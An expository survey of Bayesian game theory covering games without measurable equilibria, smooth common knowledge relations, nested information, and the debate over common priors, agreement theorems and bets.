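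Absolute continuity is sufficient for an equilibrium to exist when payoffs are well behaved, but it is not necessary. In the coordination game with the shared number, both players can go left whatever they see. Neither can then gain by deviating, even though expected payoffs are still discontinuous.

Other kinds of structure can also guarantee an equilibrium. Susan Athey studied games in which a player's best reply is to choose higher actions at higher types whenever the others do so. *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reports that when actions are finite, such games have equilibria in which each player's action rises in steps with their type, and that these equilibria approximate one with a continuum of actions. A finite list of cutoffs describes each of these strategies, so finding an equilibrium involves finitely many unknowns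 even with a continuum of types. Stinchcombe reports that Philip Reny later obtained such equilibria under weaker assumptions and without Milgrom and Weber's condition on information.

Hellman and Levy describe a game in which the pattern of what the players know ensures that an equilibrium exists. Nature draws an amount of money, positive or negative, from a bell curve. One player learns the size of the amount but not its sign, and the other learns the size, but not the sign, of the amount plus one. Each player can narrow the other's signal down to at most two values, which violates absolute continuity just as a public signal does. But within any common knowledge component, the possible amounts are separated by a minimum distance. Hellman and Levy prove that one can therefore choose an equilibrium on each component and combine the choices into a measurable strategy. With finitely many actions,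 the game has an equilibrium for any bounded payoffs.

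## Games with a continuum of types and no equilibrium

In Hellman and Levy's game about an amount of money, one can choose an equilibrium on each common knowledge component and combine the choices into a measurable strategy. In some other games, every component has an equilibrium, but no choice of one per component produces measurable strategies. Milgrom and Weber's 1985 theorem left open whether such games exist. In 2003, Simon showed that they do in *Games of Incomplete Information, Ergodic Theory, and the Measurability of Equilibria*, using a game with three players who have two actions each.

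### Three players and a random walk

A state in Simon's game is a string of *a*s and *b*s that is infinite in both directions. A fair coin toss decides each letter, and the letter at position 0 is the state of nature. Player One sees the string but cannot tell it from its mirror image about position 0. Players Two and Three cannot tell it from its mirror image about the point halfway between positions 0 and 1. Each player therefore considers two strings possible and gives them equal probability. Reflecting a string about one of these points and then the other shifts every letter by one place, so a common knowledge component is a countable set consisting of a string, its shifted copies and their mirror images.

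The payoffs resemble those of matching pennies. Player One wants to choose differently from Players Two and Three, who both want to choose the same action as Player One. Player Two also has an extra reason to go left, and Player Three an extra reason to go right. In equilibrium, at least one of these two plays their favourite action for certain, so a single number $f$ can describe what both of them do at a given string. If the players mix, Player One has to be indifferent between left and right, and this determines how $f$ changes from a string $x$ to the shifted string $Tx$:

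$$f(Tx) + f(x) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the letter at position 0 is } a,\\ -1 & \text{if it is } b. \end{cases}$$

Over two shifts, $f$ rises by 2, falls by 2 or stays the same, depending on two coin tosses, so it follows a random walk. Such a walk eventually leaves any range, and Simon argues that $f$ lies outside any given range for at least half the shifts of almost every string. But if $f$ were measurable, some range would contain it with probability 9/10, and by Birkhoff's ergodic theorem $f$ would lie outside that range for only 1/10 of the shifts on average, a contradiction. Strings at which the players don't mix in this way need a separate argument, which also leads to a contradiction.

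Simon's game still has an epsilon-equilibrium for every positive epsilon, so modellers can get as close to an equilibrium as they like. Hellman (2014) showed that this is not true of all games, with an example in which two players have two actions each and there is no epsilon-equilibrium in measurable strategies when epsilon is small enough.

### Types that copy or contradict the next type

Hellman started from an overlapping generations model by Yehuda Levy, in which each generation acts when young and its payoff also depends on what the next generation does. Each generation must therefore forecast the next one's action, and there is no last generation from which to reason backwards. Hellman turned the generations into types of two players.

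A version by Amanda Friedenberg and Martin Meier is easier to follow. It belongs to their article *The Context of the Game* (2017), and Friedenberg and Meier (2015), in an *Online Appendix*, prove that it has no measurable equilibrium. The two players choose between actions L and M. In the state of nature +1 it pays to match the other player's action, and in the state −1 it pays to mismatch. These are the payoffs, which are the same for both players:

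| Own action | State +1, other plays L | State +1, other plays M | State −1, other plays L | State −1, other plays M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| M | 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

Kojevnikov and Song, who reprint the payoffs, label the two states the other way round, which makes no difference to the argument.

Each player's type is an infinite sequence $x = (x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots)$ of +1s and −1s. Type $x$ is certain that the state of nature is $x_0$ and that the other player's type is $(x_1, x_2, \dots)$, the same sequence with its first entry dropped. A type of player 1 that starts +1, −1, −1 therefore wants to match a type of player 2 that starts −1, −1. That type of player 2 wants to mismatch a type of player 1 that starts −1. This type of player 1 wants to mismatch the next type of player 2, and so on without end.

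Suppose a type believes that its opponent plays L with probability $p$. If the type prefers to match its opponent's action, L yields $3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$ and M yields $3 - p$, so it is indifferent only at $p = 1/2$. If it prefers to mismatch, L yields $6 - 2p$ and M yields $4 + 3p$, so it is indifferent only at $p = 2/5$. The proof relies on these two numbers being different.

It also needs a way of measuring sets of types, so let a fair coin flip determine each entry of a sequence. The resulting probability measure is used only to define which sets of types are large or negligible and which strategies are measurable. It does not represent any player's beliefs.

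### Why no measurable strategies are in equilibrium

Suppose the game has an equilibrium in measurable strategies. Let $m_1$ be the probability that a random type of player 1 mixes, and $m_2$ the same probability for player 2. A type that mixes must face a type that also mixes, because one reply is strictly better than the other against a definite action.

Two types of player 1 face each mixing type $y$ of player 2, one with +1 in front of $y$ and one with −1. The type with +1 can mix only if $y$ plays L with probability 1/2, and the type with −1 only if $y$ plays L with probability 2/5, so at most one of them mixes. We can draw a random type of player 1 by first drawing $y$ and then tossing a coin for the entry in front. This type mixes only if $y$ mixes and the coin gives the sign that allows mixing, so $m_1 \le m_2/2$. By the same reasoning with the players exchanged, $m_2 \le m_1/2$.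 Together these imply $m_1 \le m_1/4$, so both probabilities are zero.

Some types mix. Type −1, +1, −1, +1, … of player 1 and type +1, −1, +1, −1, … of player 2 face each other. One wants to mismatch and the other to match, so they must play L with probabilities 1/2 and 2/5, respectively. But in a measurable equilibrium, the types that mix have total probability zero.

We can therefore set aside all sequences that lead to a mixing type after some number of steps. Write $F(x) = +1$ if type $x$ plays L and $F(x) = -1$ if it plays M. A type copies its opponent when $x_0 = +1$ and does the opposite when $x_0 = -1$, so

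$$F(x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = x_0\, F(x_1, x_2, \dots) = x_0 x_1 \cdots x_k\, F(x_{k+1}, x_{k+2}, \dots),$$

where $F$ refers to the two players in turn. Take a type that starts +1, −1, −1, and suppose that the type three steps along plays L. The type before it mismatches and plays M, the one before that mismatches and plays L, and the original type matches and plays L. If we change the second entry to +1, the same calculation gives M, M and M. Changing any single entry reverses the sign of the product while leaving the later types as they were, so it always reverses the action, even if the entry is the millionth.

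If the sequences were finite, this would cause no trouble. A type with an even number of −1s would play the same action as the last type in the chain, and a type with an odd number would play the opposite action. But almost every infinite sequence contains infinitely many −1s, so the number of −1s is neither even nor odd.

No measurable strategy can depend on every entry in this way. For any measurable strategy, there is a number $n$ and a rule that uses only the first $n$ entries and predicts the action correctly with probability at least 0.9. Pair each sequence with the one that differs from it only in entry $n+1$. The rule makes the same prediction for both members of a pair, but the strategy assigns them opposite actions, so the prediction is correct for exactly one of them. Both are equally likely, so the rule is correct with probability exactly 1/2, which contradicts the bound of 0.9.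 Hence the supposed equilibrium does not exist.

Friedenberg and Meier finish the proof differently. Rearranging finitely many entries of a sequence changes an even number of positions, so it never changes the action. The set of types that play L, if measurable, must therefore have probability 0 or 1, by a theorem of Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage. But changing the first entry swaps the types that play L with those that play M, so each group would need probability 1/2.

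The existence theorems do not apply to this game because each type is certain of facing a single opposing type, which violates absolute continuity. The beliefs are also inconsistent, since a type is certain of facing an opponent who is usually certain of facing someone else. The lack of an equilibrium does not depend on this inconsistency, because Hellman's original version has a common prior and no equilibrium either. In that version, each type assigns probability 1/3 to each of three states, but the actions affect its payoff in only one of them, so its best reply again depends on the action of just one opposing type.

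### Approximate equilibria before and after the draw

The payoffs in Hellman's version lie between 0 and 1, and the game has no epsilon-equilibrium for any epsilon below 1/100. Tolerating small losses does not help because the two cutoffs, 0.3 and 0.7, are far apart. Whatever a type does, at least one of the two types that face it expects to earn at least 0.2 more from one action than from the other in the only state where its actions affect its payoff. That state has probability 1/3, so a type with this payoff difference has to play the better action with probability above 0.85 to keep its expected loss below 0.01. Small changes to the payoffs or to the types' beliefs do not restore an equilibrium either.

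This result concerns the interim stage, where an epsilon-equilibrium limits what each type can gain by deviating. An ex ante epsilon-equilibrium limits only a player's average gain over all types. If epsilon is 0.001, for example, types with a total probability of 0.001 could each still gain a whole unit of payoff by deviating. The result does not extend to the ex ante stage. Hellman and Levy (2021), in *Equilibria existence in Bayesian games*, report that Hellman's game has an ex ante epsilon-equilibrium for every positive epsilon.

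In Friedenberg and Meier's version, where the average is taken over fair coin flips, one can write down such strategies. Every type whose sequence starts with ten +1s plays L. Every other type finds the first run of ten +1s further along its sequence, which exists with probability one, and works backwards from the L played there to an exact best reply. Only a type that starts with ten +1s can make a mistake, because it wants to match the type it faces, which may play M. In that case it gets 2 instead of 3. Such types have probability 1/1024, so the average loss is less than 0.001, and requiring longer runs reduces it further.

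Simon and Tomkowicz (2018), in *A Bayesian game without ϵ-equilibria*, describe a three-player game that doesn't have even an ϵ-equilibrium. They compare a small set of types that act foolishly to a firewall against the problems caused by measurability. In the sequence game, a single foolish type cuts off the endless chain, and the types before it can reason back from that point. Simon and Tomkowicz replaced the chain with a tree that branches in two at every step. Each point of the tree carries a 0 or a 1, decided by a fair coin. One player, called green, should choose action 0 or 1 according to whether the number at the root of the tree plus green's actions at the two smaller trees that branch off from it is even or odd. Two red players have an incentive to copy green's action and so pass it on. Because the number of smaller trees that matter doubles with every step, a rare set of foolish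 types no longer cuts off all the branches.

Simon and Tomkowicz prove that there is no ex ante epsilon-equilibrium for any epsilon up to 1/1000. That is a demanding standard when payoffs go up to 2,000, but it shows that equilibria cannot be approximated arbitrarily closely. In such an approximate equilibrium, green would almost never mix and would break the parity rule in at most 0.4% of cases. They show that when trees are grouped by the numbers in their first few levels, the rarer of green's two actions has an average share of at least a third within the groups, however many levels are used. But if green's strategy were measurable, one action would predominate in most groups once the groups were fine enough. Jacobovic and Solan report that Simon and Tomkowicz found a two-player example with the same property in 2023.

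### Do non-measurable equilibria count?

All these games have equilibria if strategies need not be measurable. In the sequence game, two types are linked if one can be reached from the other by dropping and adding entries, changing player each time. Every set of linked types is countable. In Hellman's original version, these sets correspond to the common knowledge components. Pick one type from each set and let it play L. If its sequence never settles into a repeating pattern, the rule of copying after +1 and doing the opposite after −1 fixes the actions of all the types linked to it, and each of them plays a best reply. The remaining sets also have equilibria, because they are countable and the payoffs are bounded.

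The difficulty is picking one type from each of uncountably many sets at once. Under the axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, a collection of such picks exists, but the axiom gives no rule for making them. Simon observes that someone who rejects the axiom can deny that the non-measurable sets exist. Simon therefore considers it a partly philosophical question whether such a game has an equilibrium.

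The argument for accepting these equilibria is that the draw of types is often a fiction, so only the interim stage matters. A player in the sequence game knows their own type, faces one opposing type, and can compute the payoff from either action without measuring any set. The actions of types outside their linked set don't affect that payoff. Everyone plays a best reply, which is all the interim standard requires. Hellman and Levy consider it a paradox that a game can have an equilibrium on every component but none as a whole.

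Hellman insists on measurability because nobody can explicitly construct a non-measurable strategy and because the payoffs of such a strategy have no well-defined expected value. The second reason applies to the average over all types, not to what a single type expects, but it still matters to anyone outside the game who wants to predict how often L is played. Simon and Tomkowicz point out that their game has equilibria but no equilibrium payoff in the usual sense.

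Hellman and Levy suggest adding a player whose payoff is an average over the original players' actions. If the original players' strategies are not measurable, the new player's payoff is undefined, so the enlarged game has no equilibrium of any kind. An insurer or a tax authority that deals with a population of types would be in a similar position to the added player.

The impossibility of an explicit construction is a more serious objection, because it affects the players too. Simon notes that in the usual logics of knowledge and belief, every statement about what the players know or believe corresponds to a measurable set of states. The players therefore could not work out how to play from any rule stated in these terms. In the sequence game, exchanging L and M for all types in a linked set of non-repeating sequences turns one equilibrium into another. The players on such a set have at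 least two equilibria to choose from, and they cannot rely on a measurable rule to select the same one. A non-measurable equilibrium shows that the best-reply conditions are consistent, but not how anyone could come to play it.

### Smooth common knowledge relations

Hellman and Levy asked which information structures guarantee a measurable equilibrium whatever the payoffs are. Two states stand in the common knowledge relation if they belong to the same component. The relation is smooth if there is a measurable function $\psi$ such that

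$$\psi(\omega) = \psi(\omega') \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \omega \text{ and } \omega' \text{ belong to the same component.}$$

The function gives every component its own label. When each component is countable, this is equivalent to having a measurable set that contains exactly one state from each component. We lacked such a set in the sequence game, where we had to pick one type from every linked set.

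Their theorem concerns games with finitely many players and actions and bounded payoffs, in which each type assigns all its probability to at most countably many states. If the common knowledge relation is smooth, the game has a measurable Bayesian equilibrium. Conversely, for any non-smooth relation that can arise from the beliefs of finitely many players, there are beliefs that produce it and payoffs for which no measurable equilibrium exists. One can even choose beliefs that have a common prior and under which each type considers only finitely many states possible, and the resulting game also has no epsilon-equilibrium for small epsilon.

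The converse still allows some games on a non-smooth relation to have an equilibrium. For instance, if each player has an action that is best whatever the others do, then playing those actions is an equilibrium. Without smoothness, one has to check the payoffs before concluding that an equilibrium exists.

To prove existence in the smooth case, Hellman and Levy use the labels to number the states of each component measurably. Each component then becomes a game on the states 1, 2, 3 and so on, and they show that one can measurably assign an equilibrium to every such game. Components with the same game get the same equilibrium, which avoids a separate arbitrary choice for each component. For the converse, they embed Hellman's game in the given non-smooth relation.

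A simple smooth relation arises when the state is a number and all players see only the digits after the decimal point. The states 0.37, 1.37 and 2.37 then belong to the same component. The function $\psi$ maps each state to its part after the decimal point, and the interval $[0,1)$ contains exactly one state from each component.

The points on a circle of circumference 1 give an example of a non-smooth relation if two points belong to the same component whenever steps of a fixed irrational length $c$ lead from one to the other. Repeating the step never leads back to the starting point, so each component is an infinite set scattered all around the circle. As Hellman and Levy recount, any measurable function unchanged by such a step is constant except on a set of probability zero. It therefore cannot give different labels to different components. Two players can produce much the same structure.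 If one cannot tell position $x$ from $-x$, and the other cannot tell $x$ from $c - x$, then going from $x$ to $-x$ and on to $c + x$ amounts to one step around the circle.

### How common are the exceptions?

Hellman and Levy consider non-smooth models "rare and unusual cases" that take a conscious effort to invent. They expect most applications with a continuum of states, such as models of profits, elapsed time or accumulated resources, to satisfy the conditions for an equilibrium. The published counterexamples support this view, since their authors designed them to have no equilibrium and none describes a market that an economist set out to study.

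But this is an unproven impression, and some of Hellman and Levy's examples count against it. In one, the common knowledge relation between two players is smooth. One player cannot tell a number from its negative, and the other sees only what comes after the decimal point. They then add a third player, who sees a value but doesn't know whether it is a total or the amount per person in a group of unknown size. Now any two numbers whose difference is rational belong to the same component, and the relation is no longer smooth. The third player's uncertainty is ordinary, and someone who included it in a model might not notice that the guarantee no longer held.

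Hellman and Levy study non-smooth relations whose components can be generated by repeating a single reversible step, as on the circle, and call them hyperfinite. They prove that every game with a hyperfinite relation and countably supported types has an ex ante epsilon-equilibrium for each positive epsilon, although it may have no interim one. They conjecture that this ex ante result fails for more complex relations. Simon and Tomkowicz's 2018 game does not settle the conjecture, because its states do not divide into countable components.

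Their theorem about smooth relations covers only countable components. In 2024, Levy extended the approach to games whose components may be uncountable. As Kojevnikov and Song summarize the result, if almost every component has an equilibrium and the division into components is sufficiently regular, the whole game has an equilibrium. The players may have different priors as long as they agree on which events have probability zero. However, to apply the theorem, one must already know that the components have equilibria, and for uncountable components there is often no result that guarantees this.

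### Nested information

A general existence theorem covers one class of games with uncountable components, those with nested information. Information is nested if the players can be ranked so that each knows the types of everyone ranked below. For example, a firm's managers may know everything that its large investors know, who in turn know everything that its small investors know. Jacobovic and Solan, in the published version of their article, written with Levy, prove that every game with nested information, finitely many players and actions, and bounded payoffs has a Bayesian equilibrium. The theorem does not require absolute continuity, so several players may see the same number from a continuum. Stinchcombe and Halbert White had proved a version for two players in 1992. The theorem does not apply to the sequence game, because its players cannot be ranked in this way.

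Nesting helps because it limits how many levels of the players' reasoning about one another matter. Suppose player 1 knows everything that player 2 knows. Then player 1's belief about player 2's information is just that information, which player 2 already has. With $n$ players, the first $n$ levels of such reasoning determine all the higher ones. Jacobovic and Solan can therefore approximate the players' information with finitely many types, and Harsanyi's theorem gives an equilibrium of the approximating game. That equilibrium is an epsilon-equilibrium of the original game, and finer approximations make epsilon arbitrarily small.

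Going from approximate equilibria to an exact one is harder, as they illustrate with a three-player game. Players 1 and 2 both see the same number between 0 and 1, and player 3 sees nothing. Players 1 and 2 each get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Player 3 gets 1 for playing left when the other two match, 2 for playing right when they don't, and 0 otherwise. Suppose players 1 and 2 divide the interval into pieces and alternate between both playing left on one piece and both playing right on the next, so that they always match. Player 3 then plays left, and this is an equilibrium however fine the pieces are. In the limit, as in the coordination game with a shared number, players 1 and 2 randomize independently with equal probabilities, so they match only half the time. Left is then worth 1/2 to player 3 and right is worth 1, so player 3 would switch to right.

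Jacobovic and Solan avoid this by choosing the limit one player at a time, starting with the least informed. They first fix limits for player 3's strategy and for the payoff player 3 would get from each action. For each number that players 1 and 2 might see, they then select a pair of actions that keeps recurring in the approximate equilibria, such as both left or both right. They choose these pairs so that player 3's average payoffs exactly match the limits already fixed. In the example, players 1 and 2 could both go left below 1/2 and both go right above it, and player 3 would still play left. With more levels of information, they must make such selections for a continuum of types at every level, and a theorem by Jean-François Mertens ensures that the result is measurable. The argument also works when the players have different priors, as long as they are all certain of the same ranking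 and of how each player's type determines the types below it.

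## Where a common prior comes from, and how it can vanish

The existence theorem for nested information and Harsanyi's theorem for finite games both hold even when the players have different priors. Harsanyi nevertheless preferred models with a common prior, and most economists have followed him. A common prior limits what players can knowingly disagree about and rules out certain bets between them. When the type sets are finite, the players' beliefs alone determine whether a common prior exists. With a continuum of types, the whole game can have a common prior even though none of its common knowledge components has one. The players in a component may then accept bets that the prior seemed to exclude.

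### The argument from information

Harsanyi's case for a common prior rests on a principle that Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, calls the Harsanyi doctrine. Under this doctrine, people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities, so any difference in their beliefs must come from a difference in information.

A common prior follows from this principle only with further assumptions. Each player's present belief must come from conditioning an earlier belief on new information. It must also make sense to trace these beliefs back to a point where nobody had private information, because the principle makes everyone's probabilities equal only at that point. And since the players in a Bayesian game know one another's belief maps, they must also know the prior they share.

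Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, questions the assumption itself. In Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, which most economists accept, both utilities and probabilities belong to the individual decision maker. Economists let tastes differ without asking for a reason, and Morris asks why they do not treat probabilities the same way. If two people watch the same coin and one suspected from the start that it was biased, Savage's theory does not imply that either has made a mistake.

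In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), Gul objects to tracing players' beliefs back to a stage before they receive information. He is responding to Aumann's claim that equilibrium follows from the Bayesian view of the world. If the model's states merely encode the players' belief hierarchies, neither the earlier stage nor an assumption about beliefs at that stage has any meaning. If the earlier stage is real, the model has a meaning, but Gul considers it "distinctively non-Bayesian" and the assumption of a common prior problematic.

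Aumann replied to Gul in the same year. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* quotes a typical passage from Aumann, which says the assumption expresses the idea that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only". Read this way, the assumption is about what can justify a difference between present opinions, and it doesn't need a real moment before the draw. It still depends on the doctrine that Morris questions. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* adds that arguments of this kind support only the claim that rational people in fact update on the common prior, not that they know what the prior is or that it is common knowledge.

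Hanson (2006) offers a different argument for common priors, based on where priors come from. If someone learns that they are an optimist because of a gene that has nothing to do with the facts they are optimistic about, they can hardly keep treating their optimism as a guide to those facts. Hanson concludes that if Bayesians largely agree on how their priors arose, those priors cannot differ. But two people may not agree on this, since they can also disagree about why they started out with different opinions.

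### The cycle test

When there are finitely many types, one can settle whether a common prior exists without settling this debate. In the entry game, the four states form a cycle that runs from tough-high to tough-low, soft-low, soft-high and back to tough-high. Each step joins two states that some type cannot tell apart. If there is a common prior, each type's belief determines the ratio between the prior probabilities of the two states it considers possible. Multiplying the four ratios around the cycle leads back to the starting state, so the product must be 1:

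$$\frac{p(\text{low}\mid\text{tough})}{p(\text{high}\mid\text{tough})}\cdot\frac{p(\text{soft}\mid\text{low})}{p(\text{tough}\mid\text{low})}\cdot\frac{p(\text{high}\mid\text{soft})}{p(\text{low}\mid\text{soft})}\cdot\frac{p(\text{tough}\mid\text{high})}{p(\text{soft}\mid\text{high})}=1.$$

The beliefs in the original entry game pass this test because the ratios 1/4, 4, 1/4 and 4 multiply to 1. Now suppose that a tough incumbent believes with probability 2/3 that the entrant has a high signal, while every other type gives probability 1/2 to each of its two states. The first ratio is then 1/2 and the others are 1, so the product is 1/2 and no common prior exists. The beliefs of the other three types fit only a prior in which all four states are equally likely, but the tough incumbent's belief requires tough-high to be twice as likely as tough-low.

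Passing the test is also sufficient for a common prior to exist. One can construct the prior by giving the first state any positive weight, using the ratios to find the other weights, and dividing each weight by the total. Ziv Hellman's thesis, *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors* (2012), includes a chapter written with Dov Samet that proves a general version for players who give positive probability to every state they cannot rule out. If a finite set of states forms a single common knowledge component, a common prior exists exactly when, for any two states, every chain from one to the other has the same product of ratios. Hellman and Samet note that Harsanyi had already used a condition of this kind.

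Some information structures have no cycles, so every set of beliefs is consistent with a common prior. For instance, if an entrant facing a soft incumbent never receives a high signal, the entry game has only three states, linked in a chain from tough-high to tough-low to soft-low. Whatever each type believes about the states it cannot distinguish, some prior over the three states yields those beliefs.

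When every combination of types is possible, however, consistent beliefs are rare. Nyarko (2010), in *Most games violate the common priors doctrine*, shows that they have measure zero among all possible beliefs. In a game with two players and two types each, it takes four numbers to specify the beliefs but only three to specify a prior. With three players, also with two types each, the counts are 18 and 7, and the second count as a share of the first tends to zero as players are added. Hellman and Samet show that even a tiny change in a suitable belief destroys consistency.

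Someone who accepts Harsanyi's doctrine need not worry about this. Under the doctrine, the types' beliefs come from one source, so there is no reason to expect them to vary independently. But anyone who measures people's beliefs directly, for example with a survey, should expect those beliefs to fail the test.

### Agreeing to disagree

Under Aumann's theorem, two people with a common prior who have received different information about an event must assign it the same probability if their current probabilities are common knowledge.

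To prove this, let $C$ be the common knowledge component that contains the true state, and let $A$ be the event. Since player 1's probability for $A$ is common knowledge, it is the same number $q_1$ for every type of player 1 in $C$. Each of these types considers some set of states $P$ possible, and conditioning implies that $\pi(A \cap P) = q_1\,\pi(P)$. Summing these equations over player 1's types in $C$ gives $\pi(A \cap C) = q_1\,\pi(C)$. The same calculation for player 2 gives $\pi(A \cap C) = q_2\,\pi(C)$, so $q_1 = q_2$.

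Two people with the same prior can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. In Aumann's example there are four equally likely states, 1 to 4, and the event consists of states 1 and 4. The first person can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and the second can tell only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or is 4. In state 1, the first person assigns probability 1/2 to the event, the second assigns 1/3, and each knows the other's probability. But the second person thinks the state may be 3. If it were, the first person would think it might be 4, and in state 4 the second person would be certain of the event. So the second person does not know that the first knows the second's probability, and the disagreement can persist.

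Talking can remove such disagreements. Aumann imagines two people who regard every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private. The one who sees heads assigns probability 2/3 to heads on the next toss, and the one who sees tails assigns 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how often the other has tossed the coin, one exchange may not be enough, but Aumann's result implies that they will keep revising their numbers until they agree.

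Aumann admitted that the theorem might count as evidence against common priors, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree about probabilities. He did not find this evidence conclusive, because these people may still suspect each other of systematic errors, such as the biases that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented.

### Bets that everyone expects to win

A bet specifies, for every state, an amount that each player receives or pays, and the amounts add up to zero. In the version of the entry game that failed the cycle test, the incumbent and the entrant could make the following bet:

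| State | Incumbent receives | Entrant receives |
|---|---|---|
| Tough-high | 9 | −9 |
| Tough-low | −15 | 15 |
| Soft-low | 13 | −13 |
| Soft-high | −11 | 11 |

A tough incumbent expects to gain (2/3) × 9 − (1/3) × 15 = 1. The other three types each assign equal probability to their two states and also expect to gain 1. It is therefore common knowledge that both players expect to gain, although one can gain only what the other loses.

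This cannot happen with a common prior. If every type of the incumbent and every type of the entrant expected a gain, both players' average receipts under the prior would be positive. But the payments add up to zero in every state, so the two averages must as well.

Conversely, when there are finitely many states, a common prior exists if there is no bet that every type of every player expects to win. Hellman (2013), in *Countable spaces and common priors*, attributes this equivalence to Stephen Morris and, independently, Yossi Feinberg, and recommends Samet's 1998 proof as the most accessible. Samet's proof is geometric. The distributions that could serve as a prior for one player are the weighted averages of the beliefs of that player's types, and they form a closed, bounded and convex set. A common prior is a distribution in every player's set. If two players' sets do not overlap, a flat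 surface separates them, and the coefficients in its equation, one for each state, are the payments of a bet that both players expect to win.

The equivalence helps to answer Gul. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) starts from the objection that there is no ex ante stage, and restates local versions of the assumption in terms of the players' present beliefs. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) even argues that present beliefs come first and priors second. Its example has five states. Player 1 can distinguish the first three from the last two, and player 2 the first two from the last three. Each type considers the states it cannot distinguish equally likely. A uniform common prior would produce these beliefs, but so would different priors, if player 2 had begun with the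 uniform prior and player 1 with probabilities of 1/6 for each of the first three states and 1/4 for each of the last two. The players' beliefs and their attitudes to bets are the same either way, so it matters only whether those beliefs could have come from a common prior.

Hellman reports that some economists defend common priors on practical grounds, arguing that "anything is possible" once modellers allow different priors, because they can then generate almost any outcome. Hellman's thesis shows that this is an exaggeration. It measures how far a set of beliefs is from having a common prior. The smaller the distance, the less all players can commonly expect to gain from a bet with given stakes. In the bet above, the largest payment is 15 and every type expects to gain 1. With those beliefs, no bet can give every type an expected gain of more than one fifteenth of the largest payment.

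### An endless chain of states

The cycle test shows how to calculate a prior from ratios, but on an infinite set of states the resulting weights may not have a finite total. Suppose the players' beliefs imply that all states in a countably infinite list are equally likely. If each has a positive probability, the total is infinite, and if each has probability zero, the total is zero. So the list has no uniform distribution, and beliefs that require one have no common prior.

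Simon (2000), in *Common Prior Assumption in Belief Spaces*, found that this can happen on every component of a game that has a common prior as a whole. That example has four players. Hellman and Levy present a version for two players, adapted from Ehud Lehrer and Samet. Player 1 observes a number $x$ and player 2 a number $y$, both between −1 and 1. A state is a pair $(x, y)$, and the following table gives the only pairs that can occur:

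| | $y$ is at least 0 | $y$ is negative |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ is negative | $y = x + 1$ | $y = x$ |
| $x$ is at least 0 | $y = x - c$, plus 1 if this is negative | $y = x - 1$ |

Here $c$ is a fixed irrational number between 0 and 1, such as $\sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.414$. Each cell of the table describes a line segment, or two pieces of one. Under the common prior, each of the four cells has probability 1/4, and the state is uniformly distributed within its cell. A player who has seen their own number knows that the state is one of two points, and gives each a probability of 1/2.

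The four cells resemble the four states of the entry game, but here the cycle does not close. Suppose the true state is $\omega_0 = (-0.5,\ 0.5)$. Player 1 cannot exclude $\omega_1 = (-0.5,\ -0.5)$, where player 2 could not exclude $\omega_2 = (0.5,\ -0.5)$. In that state, player 1 could not exclude $\omega_3 = (0.5,\ 0.086)$, and there player 2 could not exclude $\omega_4 = (-0.914,\ 0.086)$. After going through all four cells, we are back in the first one, but $y$ has fallen by $c$. Because $c$ is irrational, no number of further rounds leads back to $\omega_0$. The chain is also endless in the other direction, so every component is a sequence

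$$\dots,\ \omega_{-2},\ \omega_{-1},\ \omega_0,\ \omega_1,\ \omega_2,\ \dots$$

in which each pair of neighbours consists of two states that one of the players considers equally likely. On such a component, a common prior would have to give all the states the same probability, which is impossible.

Ordinary conditioning cannot turn the common prior for the whole game into one for a component, because each component is countable and has probability zero under that prior. If $c$ were 1/2, the chain would close after two rounds. Every component would then have eight states, and assigning probability 1/8 to each would give a common prior on that component.

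### A bet on the chain

Although the game has a common prior, the players on any given chain can make a bet that both expect to win. Hellman and Levy let player 2 pay player 1 the amount

$$f(\omega_n) = \begin{cases} (-1)^{n+1}\,(1 - 2^{-n}) & \text{if } n \ge 0,\\ (-1)^{n}\,(1 - 2^{n}) & \text{if } n < 0, \end{cases}$$

where a negative amount means that player 1 pays. Player 1 cannot tell $\omega_0$ from $\omega_1$ or $\omega_2$ from $\omega_3$. Player 2 cannot tell $\omega_{-1}$ from $\omega_0$, $\omega_1$ from $\omega_2$ or $\omega_3$ from $\omega_4$. Here are the payments and expected gains at four of the states:

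| State | Player 1 receives | Player 1 expects | Player 2 receives | Player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\omega_0$ | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| $\omega_1$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/2 | 1/8 |
| $\omega_2$ | −3/4 | 1/16 | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| $\omega_3$ | 7/8 | 1/16 | −7/8 | 1/32 |

At $\omega_2$, for example, player 1 considers a loss of 3/4 and a gain of 7/8 equally likely, so player 1 expects to gain 1/16. Player 2 considers $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ equally likely and expects the average of −1/2 and 3/4, which is 1/8. The pattern continues in both directions. Both players expect to gain in every state, and no payment reaches 1.

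The bet works because the chain has no end. If $c$ were 1/2, one could try the same payments on the eight states from $\omega_{-3}$ to $\omega_4$, but player 1 could not tell $\omega_4$ from $\omega_{-3}$. Player 1 pays 15/16 in one of those states and 7/8 in the other, so this type would expect to lose about 0.91 and would refuse the bet. On the endless chain, each type's possible loss is slightly smaller than its possible gain, and no type at the end has to take the loss.

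One can make such a bet on any single chain, but not measurably on all chains at once. A bet for the whole game would require choosing a state on each chain as $\omega_0$. If these choices were measurable, the payments would have a well-defined average under the common prior, and the argument from averages would again rule the bet out. The same difficulty prevented us from combining the equilibria of separate components in the sequence game.

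### Priors with an infinite total

If every state on the chain has weight 1, each type considers two states possible and believes each has probability 1/2, which is that state's share of their combined weight. Such an assignment of weights is an improper prior. Its weights are nonnegative and not all zero, the states that a type considers possible have a finite total weight, and the type's belief in each state is that state's share of the total. The sum over all states may be infinite, so under an improper prior one state can be twice as likely as another without either having a probability.

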